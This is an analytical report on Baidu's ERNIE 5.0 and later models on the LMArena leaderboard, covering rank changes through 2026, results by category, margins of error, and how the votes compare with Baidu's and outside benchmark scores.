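| Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | Anthropic | February 9 | 1,503 ±3 |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | February 11 | 1,457 ±4 |
| Seed 2.0 | ByteDance | February 15 | 1,456 ±3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | February 19 | 1,487 ±3 |

(ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, also put a Pro version of Seed 2.0 on the leaderboard in April, and the score may belong to that one.)

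Kimi K2.5 may not have passed ERNIE straight away, since they are still only 4 points apart, which is within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.6 certainly passed it straight away. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena* lists the two Opus 4.6 versions first and second, with 1,502 and 1,501 points, when they had only 12,000 to 13,000 votes each, and Gemini 3.1 Pro third. ERNIE therefore lost eighth place by February 6, after 23 days, unless one of the seven models above it dropped below it. Gemini 3.1 Pro pushed it out of the top ten by February 19, after 36 days.

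Three more models from Western companies joined the leaderboard the following week: Claude Sonnet 4.6, a February update of the GPT-5.2 model used in ChatGPT, and an early version of Grok 4.20. If all nine newcomers ranked above ERNIE, it would have been 17th, which matches its reported rank in February.

ERNIE probably did not remain the top-ranked Chinese model for much longer. GLM-5 and Seed 2.0 both lead it by about 10 points in the autumn ranking, more than chance would explain. If they were already ahead when they joined the leaderboard, Baidu lost the Chinese lead by mid-February. The lead had never been large in absolute terms, and three other Chinese companies released new flagship models within a month of Baidu's.

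### Why the rank fell so far

By autumn, all of January's leading models had moved down the leaderboard. The last column shows ranks from the November 22 leaderboard (Arena, 2026).

| Model | Score in early 2026 | Score in autumn 2026 | Change | Place in January | Place on November 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,489 | 1,486 ±4 | −3 | 1 | 24 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 1,477 | 1,465 ±3 | −12 | 2 | 60 |
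| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,471 | 1,473 ±4 | +2 | 3 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking | 1,468 | 1,474 ±4 | +6 | 4 | 47 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1,467 | 1,459 ±3 | −8 | 5 | 69 |
| ERNIE-5.0-0110 | 1,460 | 1,446 ±4 | −14 | 8 | 94 |

ERNIE's rank fell mostly because better models joined the leaderboard. A model's rank depends on how many models score above it, so it can fall even if visitors like the model's answers as much as before. The text leaderboard grew from 280 models in December 2025 to 427 in November 2026, and many of the new ones were better than anything available in January. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, lost only 3 points but dropped 23 places.

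The score needed for eighth place rose accordingly, from 1,460 points in January to 1,502 in November. Over the same ten months, the average score of the top five models rose from 1,474 to 1,516. Arena reported in its announcement of the dataset that the top-five average had risen from a little over 1,000 in May 2023 to nearly 1,500.

But ERNIE's own score also fell, by more than any of the five leaders' scores did. With its old score of 1,460, ERNIE would have been about 63rd in the autumn ranking instead of 89th. Stronger competition therefore explains roughly 55 of the 81 places it had lost by then, and the lower score explains about 26. The models between those two positions include GPT-5.1-High and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

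A 14-point difference lowered the model's rank by so many places because scores in the middle of the leaderboard are close together. In December 2025, the same difference separated fifth place from ninth.

#### Why ERNIE's score fell

Some of the drop should be expected because the score was based on about 4,400 votes. Such a score is as likely to be too high as too low, but a model is more likely to enter the top ten and make the news when its score is too high. Additional votes then tend to lower it. Chance could explain a change of up to about 11 points between January and autumn. ERNIE lost 14 points while the five leaders lost 3 on average, so its loss relative to them was about 11 points, right at that limit.

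The mix of prompts also changed, because Arena began counting mid-conversation battles in May 2026, which brought in more long prompts. ERNIE had been relatively weak on those, placing 24th in the January 16 ranking for longer prompts with 1,439 ±17 points. Anthropic held six of the top seven places in that ranking, and xAI's best model was 14th.

The changes in the overall scores match this pattern well. Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking gained 6 points, the two Grok 4.1 models lost 8 and 12, and ERNIE lost 14. Gemini 3 Pro, probably the Google model that was third on longer prompts, hardly moved. This is only a correlation across a few models, and other things changed in the meantime. Still, the new prompts are a plausible reason for part of ERNIE's decline, even if its answers were no worse than before.

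ERNIE's opponents also changed. ERNIE may have done worse against the models of 2026 than against those of late 2025, even after allowing for each model's strength. If so, the fit would lower ERNIE's score as its battles with newer models accumulated, because a single score can't represent that difference.

#### Comparing scores from different dates

These changes make it risky to compare a January score with one from November. The changes in the table range from −14 to +6, so they cannot come only from a shift in the scale's arbitrary starting point, which would have moved every score by the same amount. Grok 4.1 Thinking was 9 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking in early 2026 and is now 9 points behind, although both are 2025 models. A 10-point difference between scores from two dates can therefore arise without any difference in quality.

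Arena also occasionally changes which votes count for a particular model. On July 12, 2026, it recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards other than the text leaderboard, using only votes from July 1 onward.

Gaps between models on the same day avoid this problem and show ERNIE's decline more fairly than its rank does. In January, ERNIE 5.0 was 29 points behind the leader, with an expected win rate of 45.8 percent against it. In the autumn ranking, it was 80 points behind Google's leading model, and its expected win rate was 38.7 percent. That is a substantial decline for ten months, but the fall from 8th to 94th place probably makes it look much larger.

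On November 22, ERNIE 5.0 still ranked near its earlier competitors. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 95th, directly behind ERNIE. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 76th with extended reasoning and 81st without it, while GPT-5.1-High was 79th and GPT-5.2-High was 108th.

### ERNIE 5.1 and ERNIE 5.5

Baidu regained the lead among Chinese labs on April 29, 2026, when ERNIE 5.1 Preview joined the text leaderboard in 13th place. *Ernie-5.1 from @ErnieforDevs lands at #13 in Text Arena* (2026), which LMArena published that day under its new name, called it the highest-ranked model from a Chinese lab.

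In Arena's autumn ranking, Baidu's best entry, evidently ERNIE 5.1, has 1,467 ±5 points from 39,018 votes. That is 21 points more than ERNIE 5.0, which implies that it would win 53 percent of matchups between the two, though it has only about a third as many parameters. If scores from the two dates were comparable, it would have ranked about fifth on the January leaderboard.

ERNIE 5.1 is cheap by Western standards, at about a tenth of the price of Claude Opus 4.5, which leads it by only 3 points. Arena lists ERNIE 5.1 at $0.56 per million input tokens and $2.54 per million output tokens, while Claude Opus 4.5 costs $5 and $25.

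Its rank fell, as its predecessor's had. By autumn it was 53rd, and nine models from five other Chinese companies (Moonshot AI, Alibaba, Zhipu AI, Xiaomi and DeepSeek) had higher scores. The best of them, a Moonshot model, was 20th with 1,487 ±4 points. About half a year earlier, Baidu had the top Chinese model.

In August 2026, Baidu promised to return to the top tier, and in November it introduced its ERNIE 5.5 models. Arena's changelog had no entry for them up to October 26. On November 22, Google, Anthropic and Meta held the top fifteen places on the text leaderboard, so if Arena had added an ERNIE 5.5 model by then, it ranked 16th or lower. The model in 15th place had 1,493 points, 26 more than ERNIE 5.1. OpenAI, which Baidu had matched in January, also had no model in the top fifteen.

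## How did ERNIE 5.0 do in math, coding, expert prompts and creative writing?

ERNIE 5.0's best reported category in January 2026 was math, where ERNIE-5.0-0110 ranked second to GPT-5.2-High and ahead of every model from Google, xAI and Anthropic. Its math score came from only 315 votes and had a margin of error of ±32 points. The Decoder and AI CERTs gave no rank for it in coding, expert prompts, creative writing or instruction following. The available evidence on those categories comes from LMArena's records of other models, a few claims by Baidu and some press reports of uneven quality.

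### How LMArena sorts prompts into categories

LMArena ranks models in each category with the same method it uses for the overall ranking, but on fewer votes. LMArena's *Re-introducing Vision Arena Categories* explains that a message can have one category tag, several or none, and that a category's ranking uses only the conversations with its tag. For math, LMArena reruns the Bradley–Terry fit on the math battles alone.

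Because tags overlap, one vote can count in several rankings. A vote on a hard statistics question about a drug trial might count toward math, hard prompts, expert prompts and medicine. A model's high ranks in all four may partly reflect the same votes.

A language model tags the prompts by category. In 2025 LMArena replaced its old labeler, Meta's Llama 3 70B, with DeepSeek-V3. LMArena says it compared candidates on a small set of prompts that four larger models had already labeled. A prompt counted as math if at least two of the four labeled it math. The first two columns of figures below show the results, taken from LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. Precision is the share of tagged prompts that belong in the category according to the four larger models, and recall is the share of prompts belonging in the category that the labeler tags.

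| Category | Precision | Recall | True share of test prompts | Share the labeler tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 83% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Creative writing | 88% | 86% | 11% | 11% |
| Instruction following | 89% | 70% | 18% | 14% |
| Hard | 79% | 60% | 41% | 31% |

The last two columns are calculated from LMArena's accuracy figures. If p is the share of prompts that are really math, the labeler misses prompts equal to 10.2 percent of p and wrongly tags others equal to 18.1 percent of p, so its errors add up to 28.3 percent of p. Its total error rate was 3.2 percent, so p is 0.032/0.283, or about 11 percent. The same calculation for hard prompts gives a tagged share of 31 percent, which agrees with the "about a third" LMArena reports for the whole site.

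The choice of labeler can change a category a lot. Llama 3 had a precision of 57 percent for instruction following, so over two fifths of the prompts in that category didn't belong there. By the same calculation, the switch to DeepSeek-V3 cut the category from 28 to 14 percent of the test prompts. Math hardly changed, but about one in six prompts tagged as math isn't math by the larger models' standard. If LMArena was still using DeepSeek-V3 in January, about 53 of ERNIE's 315 math votes would be on such prompts.

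#### How few votes a category leaves

Splitting the votes by category matters more for a new model. AI CERTs reported 4,813 votes for ERNIE-5.0-0110 overall, close to the 4,400 estimated from its share of longer prompts. The table shows how many of those votes fall in each of three categories. The hard and expert rows are estimates that apply LMArena's site-wide shares to ERNIE's votes and scale the interval from the math figure.

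| Ranking | Share of prompts or votes | ERNIE's votes | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 100% | 4,813 | ±9 |
| Hard | about a third | about 1,600 | about ±14 |
| Math | 6.5% | 315 | ±32 |
| Expert | 5.5% | about 265 | about ±35 |

An interval of ±32 or ±35 around any score in the top ten of the October 2025 leaderboard would cover the whole top ten.

### Second place in math

ERNIE's math score of 1,487 points and the vote count come from AI CERTs. It is a weak source because it sells training certificates and warns readers that AI may have written some of its content. It also wrongly reports that GPT-5.2-High topped the overall table with 1,534 points, when Gemini 3 Pro was first with about 1,489.

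ERNIE's own figures look more trustworthy because they fit data that LMArena published. ERNIE's interval on longer prompts was ±17 from 1,079 votes, so 315 votes should give about ±31.5, and AI CERTs has ±32. Math's 6.5 percent share of ERNIE's votes is also plausible. On November 22, 2026, Arena counted 726,401 math votes, or 7.9 percent of the 9.2 million on the whole text leaderboard.

GPT-5.2-High's lead over ERNIE in math is unknown. The 1,534 points might be its math score, copied into the wrong sentence. If so, it was 47 points ahead, and ERNIE's expected win rate against it was 43 percent. But the same sentence lists a Google model at 1,497 points, and if that were also a math score, ERNIE would have been third.

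#### Which math category

LMArena ranks models in both "Math", one of the categories in the labeler test above, and "Mathematical", one of eight occupational categories that sort prompts by field of work. ERNIE 5.0's math result almost certainly comes from the "Math" ranking, since The Decoder wrote of the "math category" and AI CERTs of the "Math arena".

LMArena's Math category is easy to mistake for an occupational category because LMArena lists the two kinds side by side. For example, when LMArena announced ERNIE 5.1 in April 2026, it named Math, Legal & Government and Business as the model's strongest categories. The last two are occupational categories, but none of the occupational categories is named "Math".

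#### How many models were within the margin of error

ERNIE scored 1,487 ±32 points in math, so its true score was probably between 1,455 and 1,519. The reports don't give the scores of the models ranked below it, so it is unknown how many were within 32 points. As a rough guide, about ten models were within 32 points below second place on the overall leaderboard in January. If math scores were spaced similarly, about ten models ranked below ERNIE could have been as good at math or better. The number would be smaller if math separates strong models more clearly than everyday prompts do.

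LMArena publishes many category rankings, and a company or journalist naturally mentions the best one, so a second place picked from that list is weaker evidence than one in a category chosen beforehand. ERNIE's math score has a standard error of about 16 points. If a model were equally good at everything and had 20 categories with independent errors of that size, its best category score would be about 30 points too high on average. The effect on ERNIE was probably smaller, because the real categories overlap and many are larger.

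Baidu's next model, ERNIE 5.1, also ranked higher in math than overall, which is some evidence that ERNIE 5.0's strength in math was real. ERNIE 5.1 joined the text leaderboard in 13th place and was ninth in math. LMArena again picked out the model's strongest categories, but math is unlikely to have been among them both times by chance alone.

The math ranking was also very different from the overall ranking. GPT-5.2-High was sixth at best overall but first in math, and the Google, xAI and Anthropic models that filled the top five overall were all behind ERNIE in math. Either these models were weaker on the math that visitors asked about, or their lead elsewhere came from things that matter less in a math answer, such as tone. We can't tell which from the votes. Voters also miss errors, and AI CERTs cites research suggesting that they can prefer a long derivation to a short proof. Tests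 with known answers are a better way to compare how accurate the models are at math.

ERNIE's math score must have become much more certain by autumn, when the model had 36,162 votes in total. If math still made up 6.5 percent of them, about 2,400 were on math, enough for an interval of roughly ±12 points. The competition was also stronger by November 22, when second place in math required 1,530 points, 43 more than ERNIE had in January.

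### Expert prompts

LMArena launched Arena Expert on November 5, 2025, as a harder alternative to its hard-prompts category. Only 5.5 percent of prompts qualify. According to Arena's changelog, LMArena identifies them by their specificity and the depth of reasoning they require. LMArena calls the people who write them expert users, but the label is based on the prompt, so a student who pastes in a difficult exam question could presumably qualify too.

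The stricter selection is meant to separate models that look alike on everyday prompts. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* tested this with data from December 1, 2025, six weeks before ERNIE-5.0-0110 arrived. It compared style-controlled general and expert scores for 139 models with at least 1,300 points. The difference between a model's two scores is its "expert advantage".

The clearest example is the comparison between Claude Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning and Grok 4.1. Grok 4.1 was 5 points ahead on general prompts, practically a tie, but Claude Opus 4.5 was 105 points ahead on expert prompts, enough to win about 65 percent of their battles.

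| Western model | General score | Expert score | Expert advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,460 | 1,545 | +85 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking | 1,471 | about 1,523 | +52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | 1,448 | about 1,505 | +57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,491 | about 1,500 | +9 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1,465 | 1,440 | −25 |

(The approximate scores add the expert advantage to the model's overall score on December 5.)

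OpenAI's GPT-5 models and its o3 and o4 reasoning models also did better on expert prompts, by 14 to 35 points. The older GPT-4 family did worse, by 13 to 39 points. Models that reason at length before answering had a median advantage of +15, compared with a median of −9 for the others. But reasoning doesn't explain all of the difference, since Claude Opus 4.5 had a larger advantage without extended reasoning than with it.

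The study has no figures for ERNIE. Claude Opus 4.5 had 1,460 general points, the same as ERNIE-5.0-0110 in January, but equal overall scores don't imply equal expert scores. If ERNIE's expert score differed from its general score by the typical −9 to +15 points, it would have scored between 1,451 and 1,475 on expert prompts, 70 to 94 points behind Claude Opus 4.5's 1,545. That gap would be much larger than any ERNIE had overall. This is only a baseline guess, because the difference for individual models ranged from −70 to +85.

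ERNIE's result also can't be guessed from its country of origin, because Chinese companies' results differed. Alibaba's models had an average advantage of +14, second to Anthropic's +22 among the six companies in the study, and one Qwen3 model with extended reasoning reached +64. DeepSeek's average was −2.

Arena's historical dataset can provide what is missing, because it covers each category separately, including coding and creative writing. But the expert score, based on about 265 votes, would still have been too uncertain to separate ERNIE from most of the models near it.

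### The eight occupational categories

On the same day as Arena Expert, LMArena introduced rankings for eight fields of work:

- Software & IT Services
- Writing, Literature, & Language
- Life, Physical, & Social Science
- Entertainment, Sports, & Media
- Business, Management, & Financial Ops
- Mathematical
- Legal & Government
- Medicine & Healthcare

These categories group prompts by subject, while the expert label indicates how demanding a prompt is. A request to explain a common cold remedy and a question about a rare drug interaction could both count as Medicine & Healthcare, but only the second is likely to count as expert.

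Baidu claimed that ERNIE-5.0-0110 was in the top ten in several occupational categories, including science, business and finance, and healthcare. This is plausible but not very informative, because a model ranked eighth overall should be in the top ten in many categories even if it has no special strength in any of them. Without scores and vote counts, the claim also doesn't show how close ERNIE was to the best Western models in those fields.

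ERNIE would also have had few votes in each field. If every prompt belonged to exactly one field, its 4,813 votes would average about 600 per field, with an interval of about ±23. Some fields must have had fewer. If ERNIE placed ninth in healthcare, for example, its true rank could be near the top or well outside the top ten.

LMArena itself ranked ERNIE 5.1 first in Legal & Government and fourth in Business in April 2026. Those results are much stronger than a place in the top ten, but they are for a later model than ERNIE 5.0.

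### Coding and Code Arena

LMArena measures coding in two places. The text leaderboard has a coding category, based on ordinary battles in which someone asks a coding question and reads two written answers. In Code Arena, models build working websites and web applications, and can revise and debug them as they go. A model that explains an algorithm well may still fail to build a working web page.

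LMArena tightened its coding category on October 16, 2025. The category had included some prompts that only looked like code, such as text formatted in Markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists. LMArena also removed these prompts from past data, making the category smaller but more accurate. ERNIE's January coding rank was therefore based on the revised category, but neither The Decoder nor AI CERTs reported that rank.

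Code Arena took over LMArena's web development leaderboard on November 12, 2025. ERNIE-5.0-0110 had no rank there, since the changelog lists it only on the text leaderboard. Its January result therefore doesn't show how well it could build websites.

Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking led Code Arena in early 2026 with 1,510 points, 30 more than GPT-5.2-High, according to AI Info Trend. The ranking had nearly 100,000 votes. With a 30-point lead, Claude would be expected to win 54 percent of its matchups against GPT-5.2-High.

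Baidu's Chinese rivals were more active on the web development leaderboard. Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7 joined it on December 22 and a preview of MiniMax's M2.1 joined on December 29, and both were added to the text leaderboard on December 31. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash joined both leaderboards on December 23. Kimi K2.5 Thinking and GLM-5 were on the web development leaderboard by mid-February.

In May 2026, Chinese models also did well in the text leaderboard's coding category. Arena (2026) listed the best models for their cost, based on 1.15 million coding votes. Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking scored highest, with 1,563 points. GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4-High both scored 1,527, although GLM-5.1 cost less than a third as much. Models from Moonshot AI and Xiaomi were within 10 points of them. No Baidu model was among the first ten entries, but the list leaves out any model that scores lower than a cheaper one, so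 a good coding model could be missing.

### Creative writing and instruction following

Chinese media attributed Baidu's different position to its team putting much of its effort into creative writing while rivals concentrated on coding, long inputs and agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps). LMArena's data can't confirm how Baidu divided its work.

Some of the evidence does fit, though none of it is a creative writing result. The other Chinese companies submitted their models to Code Arena, but LMArena didn't list ERNIE 5.0 there, so Baidu probably didn't submit it. ERNIE ranked only 24th on longer prompts, compared with eighth overall. Baidu had also recruited experts in literature and other fields to judge the model's output.

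The most specific claim about ERNIE's writing concerns an earlier version, Preview-1203. In December 2025, Pandaily's *Baidu’s ERNIE 5.0 Preview Tops LMSYS Arena, Surpassing GPT-5.2* reported that this version outperformed Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in creative writing and on complex instructions. The article gave no category scores and left Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1, the stronger competitors at the time, out of the comparison.

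The main claim in Pandaily's article is wrong, which makes the rest harder to trust. Pandaily reported that the preview took first place on the text leaderboard with 1,451 points, the first Chinese model to do so. But Gemini 3 Pro scored about 40 points higher that month, and 1,451 points would have put the preview close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, around the bottom of the top ten. Pandaily may have mistaken first place among Chinese models for first place overall.

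GPT-5.2 was also new to the ranking. LMArena had added both of its versions less than a week before it added Preview-1203 on December 22. A category lead over either version would have been based on few votes for each model.

At best, ERNIE-5.0-0110 would have had somewhat more votes on creative writing than on math. The labeler tagged 11 percent of the test prompts as creative writing. If the same share of ERNIE's votes were on creative writing, it would have about 530 votes and an interval of about ±25. The true number may be lower, because math made up 12 percent of the tagged test prompts but only 6.5 percent of ERNIE's votes. A similar shortfall for creative writing would widen the interval to about ±34.

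Votes measure quality more directly in creative writing than in math, because a story has no correct answer and the category is meant to measure something close to reader preference. If Baidu did concentrate on writing, LMArena was well suited to show the results. Arena's dataset has text rankings with and without style control, and comparing them would help show how much of ERNIE's appeal came from length and formatting.

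## Do benchmarks with fixed answers agree with the votes?

The benchmarks and the votes agree fairly well overall. On the 21 language benchmarks that Baidu published for its finished model, ERNIE 5.0 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 (High) more often than it lost to them, and it lost to Gemini 3 Pro more often than it won. LMArena's voters also put ERNIE below Gemini 3 Pro and above Gemini 2.5 Pro. The exception is math, where ERNIE-5.0-0110 ranked second by votes, but ERNIE 5.0 had the lowest score of the five models Baidu compared on one of the best-known math competitions.

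### Baidu's own results

The scores, all percentages, come from the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report*. Eight of the 21 benchmarks show where the model is strong and where it is weak.

| Benchmark | What it asks of a model | ERNIE 5.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 (High) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions with one right answer | 74.01 | 69.33 | 51.30 | 54.00 | 28.02 |
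| MultiChallenge | Keeping to earlier instructions and details in a long conversation | 65.98 | 62.50 | 58.30 | 51.50 | 42.43 |
| Multi-IF | Obeying instructions that add up over several turns, in several languages | 85.56 | 81.15 | 70.00 | 76.10 | 71.17 |
| ACEBench (English) | Choosing and calling the right software tools | 87.70 | 80.90 | 79.30 | 80.90 | 81.40 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level questions from many academic fields | 25.81 | 37.50 | 24.80 | 21.60 | 25.10 |
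| LiveCodeBench | Programming contest problems, checked by running the code | 76.21 | 86.34 | 81.70 | 72.90 | 81.06 |
| AIME 2025 | An American high-school math contest with whole-number answers | 89.06 | 95.00 | 94.60 | 88.00 | 93.10 |
| HMMT 2025 | The Harvard–MIT tournament, a harder high-school math contest | 79.58 | 93.33 | 93.30 | 81.20 | 86.67 |

ERNIE 5.0 is best at recalling facts and following instructions. It correctly answered nearly three quarters of the SimpleQA questions, while GPT-5 answered about half. It is weakest, relative to the other models, on hard reasoning problems.

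HMMT 2025 has 30 problems, so ERNIE solved about 24, DeepSeek's model 26, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro 28 each. Gemini 2.5 Pro was half a problem ahead of ERNIE, so it means little that ERNIE came last rather than fourth. The four-problem gap to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro is harder to attribute to chance. On AIME 2025, which also has 30 problems, ERNIE solved between one and two fewer than those two models.

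This weakness seems to have appeared late in training. Baidu also tested ERNIE's base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. It led the base version of DeepSeek V3.2-Exp by 74 to 66 percent on MATH, a set of mostly easier competition problems, and by 32 to 25 percent on LiveCodeBench. Among the finished models, DeepSeek's led by 7 points on HMMT and 5 on LiveCodeBench.

Baidu's explanation is that it aimed for "robust and balanced capability development" instead of optimizing hard for competition-style tasks. The base model's results are consistent with that, although a company would naturally prefer this explanation to admitting that it had tried and fallen short. Baidu does acknowledge in its technical report "a moderate gap" to models such as Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest reasoning benchmarks.

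### Did ERNIE match GPT-5 on most benchmarks?

The technical report also claims that ERNIE 5.0 "consistently matches or outperforms" Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 (High) and DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking on most of the benchmarks. Counting the rows of its results gives ERNIE the following record, with wins listed first.

| Opponent | All 21 benchmarks | Reasoning, math, coding and academic exams (10) | Facts, instructions and tool use (11) |
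|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16–5 | 5–5 | 11–0 |
| GPT-5 (High) | 12–9 | 3–7 | 9–2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9–12 | 1–9 | 8–3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 13–8 | 4–6 | 9–2 |

Baidu's claim is correct over all 21 benchmarks. But Baidu makes it in a paragraph about general reasoning, math and coding, and on the ten benchmarks in those areas it is wrong for GPT-5, which beat ERNIE on seven. Counting every gap under one point as a match would only raise the number that ERNIE matched or won from three to four. The claim holds up better against Gemini 2.5 Pro. ERNIE lost to it on five of the ten, but two of those losses were by 0.04 and 0.02 points. If those two count as matches, ERNIE matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on seven.

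ERNIE's overall lead over GPT-5 also depends on three Chinese-language benchmarks, all of which it won. Without them, the two models are tied at nine wins each. It's reasonable for a Chinese company to test its model in Chinese, but a different choice of benchmarks could easily have produced a tie or a narrow loss.

Baidu ran the tests with its own software, ERNIE-Eval, and may not have measured every score under the same conditions. All 42 scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 end in a zero, as if rounded to one decimal place, while most of ERNIE's and Gemini 3 Pro's do not. Baidu probably took the older models' scores from other publications or from an earlier round of tests. A difference of a point or two between models is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

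Baidu's comparison also leaves out most of ERNIE's competitors on LMArena. It includes no Claude or Grok models, and neither GPT-5.1 nor GPT-5.2. Of the seven models ranked above ERNIE in January, it includes only Gemini 3 Pro.

### What outside tests found

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same benchmarks on many developers' models, tested a different version of ERNIE 5.0 from the one that ranked eighth. The company's *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview* identifies the tested model as the preview that Baidu released on November 13, 2025. Dataconomy's *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview* and Design for Online's *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview* reproduce the scores. Five of the benchmarks also appear in Baidu's results, including MMLU-Pro, which consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions.

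| Benchmark | Baidu's score for ERNIE 5.0 | Artificial Analysis' score for the preview |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 83.80 | 83 |
| AIME 2025 | 89.06 | 85 |
| GPQA Diamond | 86.36 | 77.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.81 | 12.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 76.21 | 81.2 |

Baidu's numbers are higher on four of the five. That could be because Baidu improved the model after November, or because its test conditions were kinder. The doubling on Humanity's Last Exam is large for an update of the same model, but the LiveCodeBench scores differ in the other direction, so there is no sign that Baidu simply inflated everything. (The two may also have used different sets of LiveCodeBench problems.)

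The preview scored 29.1 in March 2026 on the Intelligence Index, which combines Artificial Analysis's tests. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* lists version 4.0 scores of 51 for GPT-5.2, 49 for Claude Opus 4.5, 48 for Gemini 3 Pro and 42 for GLM-4.7. If ERNIE's score is from the same version, the preview was 13 points behind GLM-4.7. In January's votes, however, ERNIE-5.0-0110 was ahead of GLM-4.7.

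The preview's very low score on a test of reasoning over long documents, 6.7 percent, accounts for part of this. The index averages ten benchmarks, so if they are weighted equally, a score of 60 percent on that test would have raised the total by about 5 points, leaving it still well below GLM-4.7's. LMArena's voters had also found ERNIE weaker on longer prompts, so the votes and the benchmark agree on this point.

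Outside results in competition math support Baidu's own. The preview scored 85 percent on AIME 2025, which means it missed four or five of the 30 problems. Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark* lists GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, at 99.0 percent and Gemini 3 Flash at 97.0. GPT-5.2 led both this test and LMArena's math ranking. Gemini 3 Flash did much better than ERNIE on the test but ranked below it in the votes.

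Fixed tests also have a weakness, since published problems can end up in a model's training data. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* mentions this as one reason scores on AIME 2025, MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench had become so high that the company dropped all three from the index. Leaked problems could have raised the rivals' scores, but they probably don't explain ERNIE's low ones. ERNIE 5.0 came out months after GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Baidu had at least as much opportunity to train on the 2025 problems, even by accident.

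### Second in math by votes, last in a math competition

Gemini 3 Pro solved about four more of the 30 HMMT problems than ERNIE 5.0, yet voters ranked ERNIE-5.0-0110 above it in math. Several reasons could explain this, and more than one could be true.

#### What people ask

Most prompts in LMArena's math category aren't competition problems. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 8,035 math prompts from battles on the site between April and July 2025. GPT-5.2 classified only 2,773 of them, or 35 percent, as having a definite, verifiable answer.

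GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash then marked both models' answers to these prompts, and only the 2,143 battles on which their marks agreed were kept. Both answers were right in 67 percent of these battles, only one was right in 23 percent, and both were wrong in the remaining 10 percent or so.

If these shares hold for the 315 votes behind ERNIE's second place in math, about 109 of those votes were on problems with a definite answer. One model would have been right and the other wrong in only about 25 of those 109.

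That number is rough. The battles on which the two markers disagreed probably included many of the harder problems, and leaving them out would make the prompts look easier than they were. But the models of January 2026 were better than those of mid-2025, so both answers were presumably right more often.

The explanation that voters' prompts are easy is also consistent with what is known about ERNIE's training. Its base model did well on MATH, and Baidu says it chose not to concentrate on competition-style tasks. Such a model could help a visitor with algebra homework as well as Gemini 3 Pro does and still score lower on HMMT.

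#### Whether voters notice mistakes

Jung and colleagues found that when only one answer was right, voters chose it 74 percent of the time. Among the errors voters missed, the researchers mention complex formulas and calculations that need precision, such as discounts, taxes and square roots, which many voters could have caught with a calculator.

Other checks of people's votes gave broadly similar results. LMArena had three experts judge 100 battles between models with web search. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the users 68 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a platform where researchers compare answers about scientific literature, reports a more favorable result. Reviewers judged 73.7 percent of 133 votes from the research community clearly reasonable, 17.3 percent debatable and 9.0 percent wrong. People may judge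 better in their own field, but these questions rarely had a single right answer, and the reviewers were checking their own platform.

The 74 percent figure makes it possible to estimate how much accuracy affects a math score. Suppose model A solves a share a of the problems and model B a share b. The share of battles in which only A is right, minus the share in which only B is right, is a − b. If voters pick the right answer 74 percent of the time in those battles and are evenly split in all others, then:

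A's expected win rate = 50% + 0.24 × (a − b)

On HMMT, GPT-5 solved 93.3 percent and ERNIE 79.6 percent, a difference of 13.7 percentage points. Even if every visitor asked HMMT problems, GPT-5's expected win rate would therefore be only 53.3 percent. That is a lead of 23 Arena points, less than the ±32 confidence interval on ERNIE's math score. On everyday prompts, where two strong models might differ by 3 percentage points in accuracy, the lead would shrink to 5 Arena points.

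The calculation counts the other 26 percent as votes for the wrong answer. Some may have been ties, which would make accuracy matter more. If all were ties, the lead on HMMT problems would be about 35 points, which is still only slightly more than ERNIE's margin of error.

Even a large difference in mathematical ability produces only a small difference in votes, so chance or a better writing style can make the model that is weaker at math rank higher.

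#### How the answer reads

In the data of Jung and colleagues, voters picked a winner in 56 percent of the battles where both answers were right. That is about 800 votes, compared with about 490 battles in which one answer was right and the other wrong. Something other than the final answer decided those 800 votes, and the researchers suspect it was the style of explanation.

GPT-5.2 tagged the answers for six traits. Of the winning answers, 50 percent were concise, 48 percent were elaborate and 39 percent were richly structured. Voters evidently had no general preference for long or short math answers. Standing out from the other answer seemed to matter instead, since the two answers in these battles shared fewer traits than randomly paired answers did.

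MiniMax's M1, an earlier Chinese model, made a similar jump in the same data, ranking 19th overall but first in math. The study attributes this to its concise answers, clear structure and step-by-step derivations. M1 was also fourth in accuracy, so its style was not making up for weak math. ERNIE's HMMT rank may not reflect its accuracy on visitors' prompts, but if it does, the gap between its math ranking and its accuracy is wider than M1's.

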